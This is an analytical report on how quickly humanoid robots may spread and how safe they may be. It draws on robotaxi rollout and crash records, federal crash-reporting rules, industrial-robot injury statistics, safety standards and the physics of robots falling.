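Some critics argue that robots will spread when they work dependably, and that price is secondary. A simple calculation for chores supports this view. Suppose loading a dishwasher takes a person 10 minutes, and each time the robot fails, someone spends 15 minutes fixing the problem. A robot that fails one time in five saves an average of 7 minutes per load. A robot that fails half the time saves 2.5 minutes, and one that fails two times in three saves no time, even if the robot were free.

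A robot's lifespan affects the cost of owning it, just as its price does. If the $20,000 robot in the earlier example lasts two years instead of five, owning it costs $1,000 a month instead of $500. Halving its price would only offset the shorter life.

Unitree's early G1 had a low price but could work only briefly. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that it could hold 2 to 3 kg with bent arms for only two or three minutes before overheating, and then needed about an hour before it could resume real work. Even if each robot worked five minutes an hour, a company would need 12 of them, costing $192,000 in total, to keep one working at all times. Knuhtsen and colleagues believe later versions are close to good enough for real jobs, and estimate that more than 250 Unitree robots are doing such jobs, but they had no test data on how long the improved joints last.

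However, entertainment and research customers bought tens of thousands of humanoids while the machines were still unreliable, and cheaper models made these purchases possible. Price cannot explain all of the growth. Unitree's humanoid sales rose more than tenfold in 2025 while its average price fell by about a third, and its robots' appearance on China's Spring Festival television gala also attracted buyers.

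Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says cost, technology and market acceptance all limit large-scale use, according to 胡. Their importance probably differs by market. Price matters most for robots that people buy to watch or program, because these robots still serve their purpose if they fall or fail at a trick. Reliability matters most for housework and factory jobs, and tests of language-controlled robots give some idea of how far off it is. Cheap robots could therefore become common around children well before dependable ones do.

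## The rollout and crash record of autonomous vehicles

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for a heavy machine that moves itself among untrained people. Google's project, which became Waymo, took about 16 years to reach a fleet of 1,000 vehicles. Waymo now has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Uber and Cruise each gave up on robotaxis after one of their cars ran into a pedestrian.

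### Promises and arrival

Google started developing self-driving cars in 2009, and within a few years executives across the industry were promising that the public would soon ride in them.

| Year | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people can use the cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, 3 years late |
| 2016 | Lyft: most of its rides in autonomous cars by 2021 | Almost none were |
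| 2016 | Ford: cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing fleets in 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| 2016 | Tesla: a car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip that year |
| 2017 | General Motors: large-scale robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |

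The two companies that did deliver a service were about three years late, and their services were small at first. In 2018 Waymo announced plans for up to 82,000 cars, including 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022. In October 2026 it had 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). If it succeeds, its whole fleet will be as large as the Jaguar fleet it had planned for about five years earlier.

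| Milestone for Google and Waymo | Date | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Project begins | 2009 | 0 |
| First public-road trip with no driver or staff on board | October 2015 | 7 |
| Driverless service open to the public | October 2020 | 12 |
| 1,000 vehicles | Around early 2025 | 16 |
| 4,000 vehicles | October 2026 | 18 |
| 10,000 vehicles | Early 2027 to mid-2028 | 18 to 19 |

The early date in the last row assumes that Waymo meets its plan, which includes 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. To reach that number, Waymo would have to add as many cars in ten weeks as it had accumulated since 2009. The later date assumes that the fleet keeps growing as it did from November 2025, when Waymo had about 2,500 cars, to October 2026.

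### The fleets in 2026

Waymo serves 15 cities and averages more than half a million paid rides a week, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. About 357,000 of those weekly rides are in California, where Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo's growth has slowed. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at this rate Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026, but the next doubling, to 500,000, took about 11 months. Forecasters who extend the recent growth of humanoid shipments to 2030 could overestimate in the same way.

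Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened an audit the same day, estimates that there are about 1,000 Cybercabs but says Tesla started with a small number. Tesla's robotaxi service as a whole had by then driven just over a million miles without a supervisor in the car (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026).

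China's largest operators reached roughly 1,000 vehicles each in 2025. Baidu's Apollo Go had passed 1,000 by mid-year and gave 250,000 driverless rides in its best week that autumn. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and aimed for 3,000 by the end of 2026. If Pony.ai and its competitors have kept to their plans, the world total may already be close to 10,000, about 17 years after Google began developing self-driving cars.

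### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on a test driver, who was looking at her phone. The company suspended testing for months and sold the self-driving unit in 2020.

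Uber's cars had driven about 3 million autonomous miles by then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so at that rate Uber could have expected about 0.04 deaths. One death in 3 million miles is a rate of 33 per 100 million, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 186. The crash exposed serious faults in how Uber ran its tests, but a single event could not show how much more dangerous its cars were than human drivers.

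Cruise grew faster than Waymo for a time. In August 2023, California let both companies run paid driverless services in San Francisco around the clock. Cruise had about 400 driverless cars at the time. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

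California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

Cruise's crash record had probably been poor before October. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reviewed reports of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person might have reported to the police. It counted 41 such crashes for Cruise's driverless cars. Cruise said it had driven about 5 million driverless miles, which gives roughly 8 crashes per million miles. The study's rates per million miles for the San Francisco area are 1.56 for Waymo and 2.4 for human drivers.

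This comparison is rough, because Cruise drove mostly in the dense city centre and did not publish mileage in enough detail for the IIHS study to calculate a rate. Still, two companies with similar technology in the same city apparently differed by a factor of about five. Earlier in 2023, Cruise had claimed that its cars crashed less than half as often as human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles.

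### The federal reporting order

Researchers can make these comparisons because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) makes companies report crashes. Its Standing General Order, issued in 2021, applies to crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules for driverless cars:

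- **Within five days**, a company must report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag, a tow, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- **By the middle of the next month**, it must report other crashes with property damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the driverless car did the striking.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 introduced the $1,000 threshold. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that monthly reports previously covered every crash in which the automation had been engaged. NHTSA wanted to filter out minor cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the earlier reports in their sample too minor for a reasonable person to call the police. Crash totals from before and after the change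 are therefore not comparable, and a fall in reports after June 2025 would not by itself mean the cars had become safer.

Consumer Reports criticised the amendment for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting. A company has to report only crashes it has heard about. According to *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. Robotaxi operators watch their own fleets closely, but Ford had sold its car to a private owner, and 1X will sell many NEOs to private owners too.

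NHTSA does not collect mileage through the order. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not as a way to compare companies on equal terms. It expects about 9,600 reports a year, each taking roughly two hours of work. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

Simple counts of the reports can also mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and found several quirks in the reporting. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered "remote", so a search for cars with no driver finds almost only Waymo's. Tows are a poor measure of damage, because operators tow a robotaxi that cannot continue, even after a light bump. In 791 crashes only the driverless car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

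Operators also write the crash descriptions, which Jang classified with a language model. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Humanoid makers' incident reports will probably have the same problems, particularly about whether an AI or a remote operator was in control.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

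Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those in police records for human drivers in the same places. This human benchmark excludes freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, and adds an estimate of the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
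|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These rates imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The smallest significant reduction was 48%, for front-to-rear crashes, which now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Somebody else is at fault in most of them. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle.

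Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles.

The IIHS study provides a check on Waymo's assessments of its own safety. It is independent apart from using Waymo's mileage, and it found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. Its Waymo sample contained only 64 crashes, but the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

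Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends more on the choice of human benchmark than on who calculates it. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the difference. Most of it presumably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs. Waymo does better than human drivers on either benchmark, by 90% or 76%, but with a fivefold difference between the benchmarks, a less safe vehicle could look better than human drivers on one and worse on the other.

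Another objection is that many Waymo cars have nobody in them to injure. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes were empty, and these crashes caused injuries less often. If every car had carried a passenger and the crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 75% using the IIHS figures, or 72% using Jang's.

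Critics also point out that the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers travel. Teoh and colleagues accept comparisons with all drivers and with only sober, attentive ones, but add that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a car safe. The figures exclude freeways and snow, and the IIHS researchers warn against applying them to other companies or to new cities.

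### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet without a single death needs

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

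to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles, and some have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe died after running into the back of a Waymo. Waymo was apparently not at fault in either crash, but its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

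The largest driverless fleet in America has been in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, which puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at 2.3 per 100 million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads. The fatal crash data therefore do not yet establish with 95% confidence that the fleet is in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, though its record on serious injuries makes that very likely.

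Companies with much less experience make broader claims. In July 2026 Tesla's AI chief said the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable incidents" included every injury crash, that record would rule out only rates above 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, which is more than twice Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin.

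### Lessons for speed

Waymo still expands one area at a time, but much faster than it used to. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A humanoid maker can expand in a similar way in warehouses, by preparing one building and copying the layout in the next. But it can't survey every customer's home, and people rearrange their homes far more often than cities rearrange streets.

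Even after removing the driver, robotaxi companies use remote staff to advise cars that get stuck or can't determine how to proceed. In 2023 Cruise's chief executive said its cars received such help 2% to 4% of the time. If a humanoid robot needed help that often, an operator earning $20 an hour would add 40 to 80 cents to the cost of each hour of the robot's work, compared with $5 if the operator controlled it a quarter of the time. The robotaxi precedent suggests that companies can scale up before they eliminate remote help, as long as it is rare.

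Waymo took a little over four years after opening its driverless service to the public to reach 1,000 cars, and will take at least six to reach 10,000. If a humanoid maker starts selling a robot in 2027 that does chores without a remote operator, the same pace would put 1,000 in homes in about 2031 and 10,000 in 2033 or later. The comparison applies only to robots that work unsupervised near people. Makers can ship entertainment robots, or robots that depend on operators, much sooner, and they shipped more than 10,000 humanoids in 2025.

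Humanoids could also spread faster than robotaxis because a chore robot can be useful before it is nearly perfect. A car that makes one bad mistake every thousand miles is useless without a driver, but people may still want a robot that breaks one plate a week. If they accept such mistakes, however, less reliable machines would enter homes.

The Uber and Cruise cases suggest that a single serious injury can stop a company. But Waymo kept expanding after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old child near a school in January 2026, causing minor injuries and prompting a federal investigation. The child's injuries were less severe than those in the other two cases, and nobody accused Waymo of hiding evidence. A stoppage at AgiBot or Unitree would affect the total number of humanoids deployed, since together they shipped about three quarters of the robots in Counterpoint's count for the first half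 of 2026. Other makers would probably carry on, as Waymo did after Cruise stopped.

### Lessons for injury rates

Early autonomous fleets had test drivers, who prevented some crashes that the software would have caused. If a supervisor catches nine out of ten dangerous errors, removing the supervisor multiplies the injury rate by ten unless the software improves first. The injury rate of early NEO robots will likewise depend on human help, because 1X's employees will operate them for the harder chores.

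Crashes during supervised testing can also make a company's safety record look worse than that of its public service. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened during driverless operation, at no more than about 8 km/h, while the two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver on board. Without the miles driven in each mode, the crash count is weak evidence of how dangerous a ride is.

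Small samples made early driverless records unreliable too. Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million miles without a driver. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles, so the cars could have been far safer than human drivers or nearly twice as dangerous. Waymo has since shown that its cars were safe, but Cruise also published encouraging figures after its first million miles.

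Waymo's mileage can be converted into hours, the unit used for robots. If its cars average 15 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 18 million hours of driving, roughly 280 times the operating hours that Agility reports for Digit.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, hours per crash | Human drivers, hours per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 99,000 | 18,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 6 million | 310,000 |

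These figures are for the best American operator after 17 years of development. A new humanoid is closer in maturity to Cruise in 2023 or Uber in 2018, so the Waymo column would be an optimistic guide even if cars and robots were equally dangerous when something went wrong.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A car can do far more damage than a home robot. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 2,000 kg car at 25 miles per hour has about 125,000 joules, and a 30 kg NEO at its walking speed of 1.4 metres per second has about 29 joules. The walking NEO has about 1/4,000 of the car's energy, and most collisions with it would cause a bruise at worst.

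A humanoid is more dangerous when it falls than when it walks. If NEO's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 235 joules, eight times its kinetic energy when walking. A 66 kg humanoid, the average weight in the IEEE study group's database, would release more than 500 joules from the same drop. That is still a small fraction of the car's energy, but it could kill a small child. The calculation also leaves out knives, boiling water and stairs, where a small push can cause a severe injury.

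Robots will spend much more time close to people than cars do. A pedestrian is usually within a metre of a moving car for a few seconds a day, while a toddler may follow a robot around the kitchen for an hour. Robots should therefore have more contacts with people per hour than cars, but the injuries per contact should be much milder. This means the Waymo ratio of one serious crash to about 60 with any injury can't be applied to homes.

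California could stop Cruise within weeks because the company needed a permit to operate. Households don't need a permit to use a robot, so stopping a dangerous home robot would require a recall, lawsuits or a decision by its maker. All of these may take longer unless the maker can disable its robots remotely. Waymo also owns and maintains its fleet and can take every car off the road in a day. Robots rented by subscription are closer to that arrangement than robots people buy.

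Homes also lack the data that made Waymo's comparison possible. Police record road crashes and governments estimate miles driven, but nobody publishes the number of injuries per hour of loading dishwashers or folding laundry. Home robots also have no standard incident report like NHTSA's for crashes. Both humanoid makers and outsiders would therefore struggle to show whether a robot was safer or more dangerous than a person doing the same chores.

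## Injuries from industrial and warehouse robots

In the United States, industrial robots have killed roughly one person a year for every 100,000 robots in use. Injuries that need treatment are probably several hundred times as common as deaths. Most of these robots work behind fences, and people go near them mainly to repair, clean or program them. A humanoid that shares a workspace with people lacks that protection, and one with legs can fall when its power is cut.

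### Deaths

Injury statistics have no separate category for robots, so researchers have to search written accounts of accidents. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each account to check that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne also describes an investigated accident in which a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker removing debris from it.

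Turning the deaths into a rate requires the number of robots in use. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted 393,700 industrial robots in American factories in 2024, according to IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). There were far fewer in the 1990s. If the number rose steadily from 50,000 in 1992 to 250,000 in 2017, the average was 150,000, and the total exposure was 150,000 × 26 = 3.9 million robot-years. Seven of Layne's deaths involved mobile robots, most of which are not in IFR's industrial count. The other 34 give

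34 ÷ 3.9 million ≈ 0.9 deaths per 100,000 robot-years.

If each robot runs 4,000 hours a year, the rate is one death per 460 million robot-hours, or about 0.87 deaths per 100,000 robot-years. The rate per 100,000 robot-years would be 1.3 if the average number of robots were 100,000, and 0.65 if it were 200,000.

The number of deaths per robot has probably fallen. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years studied and 22 in the next 13. If the number of robots grew as assumed, these counts imply that the rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.8 deaths per 100,000 robot-years.

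Layne thinks he missed some deaths because many accounts were short and his search left out words such as "manipulator". Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, presumably using a broader definition of robots, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. Their count would double the rate to about 1.8.

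A keyword search can also overcount deaths. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, lists five deaths under the keyword "robot" between September 2022 and February 2024 in its *Accident Search Results*, but one of the workers died of natural causes. The remaining four would give a rate of about 0.7 deaths per 100,000 robot-years, close to the rate from Layne's data.

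Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Press Releases*. At the American rate of deaths per robot, they would kill about 45 people a year.

### Serious injuries and insurance claims

Employers under federal OSHA must report any injury that leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly fractures of the legs and feet. Employers filed 9,034 severe injury reports in 2024, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026), so robots account for only about 0.1% of such reports.

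Federal OSHA covers only about half of American workers. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* explains that 22 of 54 states and territories run their own programmes, and that the federal data exclude their severe injuries. If the country averaged 300,000 industrial robots over the eight years and half of them were under federal OSHA, the exposure was 1.2 million robot-years, and stationary robots caused 4.5 severe accidents per 100,000 robot-years. The true rate is probably higher, partly because Michigan and Indiana, which have many car factories, run their own programmes, so less than half of the robots may be under federal OSHA. After the first year of reporting, OSHA also estimated that employers might be failing to report half or more of their severe injuries. If half went unreported, correcting for that alone would raise the rate to about 9.

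Insurance claims include milder injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Ohio's state insurer and found 1,076 robot-related claims. In 917 of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work. The other 159 workers missed at least eight days. Of these, 76 had permanent disabilities and one died.

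These claims include some injuries in which the robot did not strike the worker. About 58% involved contact with an object or equipment, 21% involved overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and 11% involved falls, slips and trips. The robot was unpowered in at least 202 cases. Humanoids will cause similar injuries, for instance when someone tries to lift a 66 kg robot that has fallen over.

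Suresh and colleagues did not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts, but the number of robots allows a rough estimate. The Brookings Institution put Ohio's total at about 20,000 in 2015. If the state averaged 17,000 robots from 2001 to 2020 and the insurer covered two thirds of them, the same share as for workers, the exposure was 17,000 × 20 × 2/3 ≈ 227,000 robot-years. That gives one claim per 210 robot-years and one absence of eight days or more per 1,400. Both rates are probably too low, since most very large employers insure themselves and some injured workers never file a claim.

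Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped. They also cite research from developing countries in which injuries rose in the first years after companies introduced robots and fell later. Many humanoid users are now in those first years.

Germany's accident insurers recorded an average of 276 ordinary and 7 severe accidents a year from 2005 to 2012, according to Uni Kassel's *Robotik & KI*. These figures include accidents with automatic machines and transfer lines, so they overstate the number caused by robots. South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. Figures in IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) imply that Germany had about 280,000 industrial robots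 in 2024 and South Korea about 392,000. The table assumes averages of 145,000 robots in Germany from 2005 to 2012 and 200,000 in South Korea from 2009 to 2019.

| Data | Outcome | Events | Robot-years (estimated) | Rate per 100,000 robot-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1992–2017 (Layne) | Death, stationary robots | 34 | 3.9 million | 0.9 |
| US, 2015–2022 (Sanders and colleagues) | Severe accident, stationary robots | 54 | 1.2 million | 4.5 |
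| Germany, 2005–2012 | Severe accident | 56 | 1.16 million | 5 |
| South Korea, 2009–2019 | Reported injury to an operator | 369 | 2.2 million | 17 |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 (Suresh and colleagues) | Eight or more days off work | 159 | 227,000 | 70 |
| Germany, 2005–2012 | Any reported accident | 2,264 | 1.16 million | 195 |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 (Suresh and colleagues) | Any claim | 1,076 | 227,000 | 470 |

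Most of the variation comes from what each system counts. The American severe injury reports probably miss many cases, because the severe-accident rate is only five times the death rate, while Ohio had 76 permanent disabilities and one death. Ohio's data are the best of these sources for injuries that need treatment, because they include mild cases and three reviewers checked each case. The rate of 470 claims per 100,000 robot-years equals one claim per 850,000 robot-hours if each robot runs 4,000 hours a year.

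### How robots change injuries without touching anyone

Robots can prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. The economist Rania Gihleb and her co-authors compared American regions whose industries adopted robots at different rates. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that having 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. Gihleb and her co-authors also found a 4% fall in the physical intensity of work and a 5% fall in disability in German data.

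The American result would mean that each robot prevents about nine injuries a year (12 ÷ 1.34), which is hard to believe. The study measured robots per worker across a whole region, but robots and injuries are both concentrated in certain factories, so dividing one figure by the other exaggerates the effect of a single robot. The study is better evidence that robots reduce injuries in manufacturing than of how many each one prevents.

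Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran studied Amazon warehouses and found about 40% fewer severe injuries where robots were in use, but about 77% more minor ones. The robots carry shelves to workers who stand at picking stations, so the workers walk and climb less but repeat the same reaching and twisting movements more often. If a worker's output triples and the risk per item halves, the risk per hour still rises by 50%.

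An earlier investigation found that serious injuries were about twice as likely at Amazon's robotic sites as at its other sites, according to International Business Times' *Automation-Driven Injuries Are Rewriting Missouri's Workers'-Comp Playbook*. The investigation may have counted as serious some injuries that the three researchers counted as minor. A simple comparison of sites also cannot separate the effect of the robots from differences in size, products and work quotas.

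Humanoids could have similar indirect effects. Digit spares people from lifting totes, but if it speeds up one part of a line, the people at the next station may have to work faster. Employers will rarely attribute a worker's sore shoulder to a robot at another station. These injuries need a separate estimate because they depend on the pace managers set as well as the hours the robots run.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a little under 3 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked in American manufacturing and between 4 and 5 in warehousing, or about one per 70,000 hours and one per 45,000 hours respectively. These rates provide a baseline, but they are per hour of human work and include injuries from every cause, so they are not directly comparable with the robot rates in the table.

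### What keeps the rates low

Fences keep people away from industrial robots while the machines run at full speed. If someone opens the gate, an interlock stops the robot. According to *Industrierobotik* (Umbreit, 2021), a presentation by a German accident insurer, the reset button must be out of reach from inside the fence, so that nobody can restart the robot while standing next to it. The person pressing the button must also have a clear view of the danger zone.

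People still have to go inside robot installations to fix things. Umbreit reports that more than three quarters of accidents at German installations happened while someone was clearing a fault. In the slow mode for such work, the robot may move at no more than 250 mm per second, and only while the operator holds a switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes harder, as a frightened person might.

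The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, also sets requirements for the safety controls. Umbreit gives the usual level as "performance level d", which means a rate of between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours. The design must also keep the safety function working after a single fault.

Some robots work without fences. Umbreit lists four methods that make this possible:

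- A person guides the robot by hand.
- The robot stops when someone enters its workspace.
- The robot tracks people and keeps a safe distance.
- The robot limits its power and force so that contact does little harm.

For the last method, ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for each part of the body, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has absorbed them. The limits are based on when adults start to feel pain, which is well below the level that causes serious injury. For a brief blow to the chest, the force limit F is 280 newtons. The standard's model treats the chest as a spring with stiffness k = 25,000 newtons per metre, attached to a 40 kg body. The highest permissible speed is then

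v = F ÷ √(μk), where μ = (robot's mass × 40) ÷ (robot's mass + 40).

To stay within the limit when walking into someone, a 66 kg humanoid would have to move at less than about 0.35 metres per second, and the 30 kg NEO at less than 0.43. NEO walks at 1.4 metres per second. Its soft body would spread the blow and reduce the peak force, so it might meet the limit at a somewhat higher speed, but a hard-shelled humanoid at normal walking speed would exceed it.

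Falls exceed the limits by much more. The chest limit corresponds to about 1.6 joules, and a falling NEO releases about 235. Not all of that would reach a person, but even a tenth would be far above the limit.

Force limits for blunt contact are also a poor guide to injuries from sharp objects, such as a knife held by a humanoid chopping vegetables. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center used a lightweight robot arm to press tools such as knives and screwdrivers into soft tissue. The tools went in deep when the arm had no collision detection.

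### Why an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

An emergency stop on an ordinary machine cuts the power either at once or after bringing the machine to a halt. In both cases, brakes hold an industrial arm in place. If a standing humanoid's joints go limp, its hips can drop 0.8 metres in as little as 0.4 seconds. If brakes lock its joints instead, it topples over without bending.

A post that leans slightly falls slowly at first and then faster. The tilt grows roughly as

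θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t ÷ √(l ÷ g)),

where θ₀ is the initial tilt, l the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration of gravity. With a centre of mass 0.9 metres up and an initial lean of 2 degrees, the robot reaches 45 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. Someone who is looking at it might get clear in that time, but someone with their back turned would not.

If a humanoid robot topples like a uniform post of length L, the top of its head hits the ground at √(3gL). For a 163 cm robot, this is 6.9 metres per second, about 28 times the speed limit for an industrial arm in slow mode. A person who presses the emergency stop to protect a colleague could therefore injure that colleague by making the robot fall.

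A humanoid can avoid falling by sitting or kneeling before it cuts the power. This takes a second or more and requires working motors, sensors and balance software. If the balance software has failed, the robot can't safely keep running or stop.

ISO intends its draft standard for dynamically stable industrial robots, 25785-1, to settle how these machines should stop and what protection people need if one falls. The hardest part may be deciding how reliable the balance controller must be. If it had to meet the lower end of performance level d, one dangerous failure per million hours, showing this by testing would take 3 million hours without such a failure, by the rule of three. That is about 46 times the hours Agility's whole fleet has logged. Engineers normally show reliability by analysing components and their failure modes rather than by long test runs, but this analysis is much harder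 for a neural network. The draft covers only industrial use, so robots in homes would need another standard.

### Agility's Digit 5 and Europe's new rules

On September 15, 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, the first Digit designed to work near people without a barrier, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". Barriers limit injuries but also sales, so Agility has a strong commercial reason to remove them.

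Digit 5 uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, processes the data on board, and then moves away, stops or sits. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, so it would fall with less energy.

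This works only if the robot detects a person far enough away to sit before they come within range of a fall. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to detect them and 1.5 seconds to sit. The person covers 2.9 metres in that time. A toppling robot could reach another 1.6 metres, so the robot should react when the person is about 4.5 metres away. Aisles and corners in a warehouse often hide people until they are closer than that. Agility has not published how often Digit 5 fails to detect a person or how long it takes to sit.

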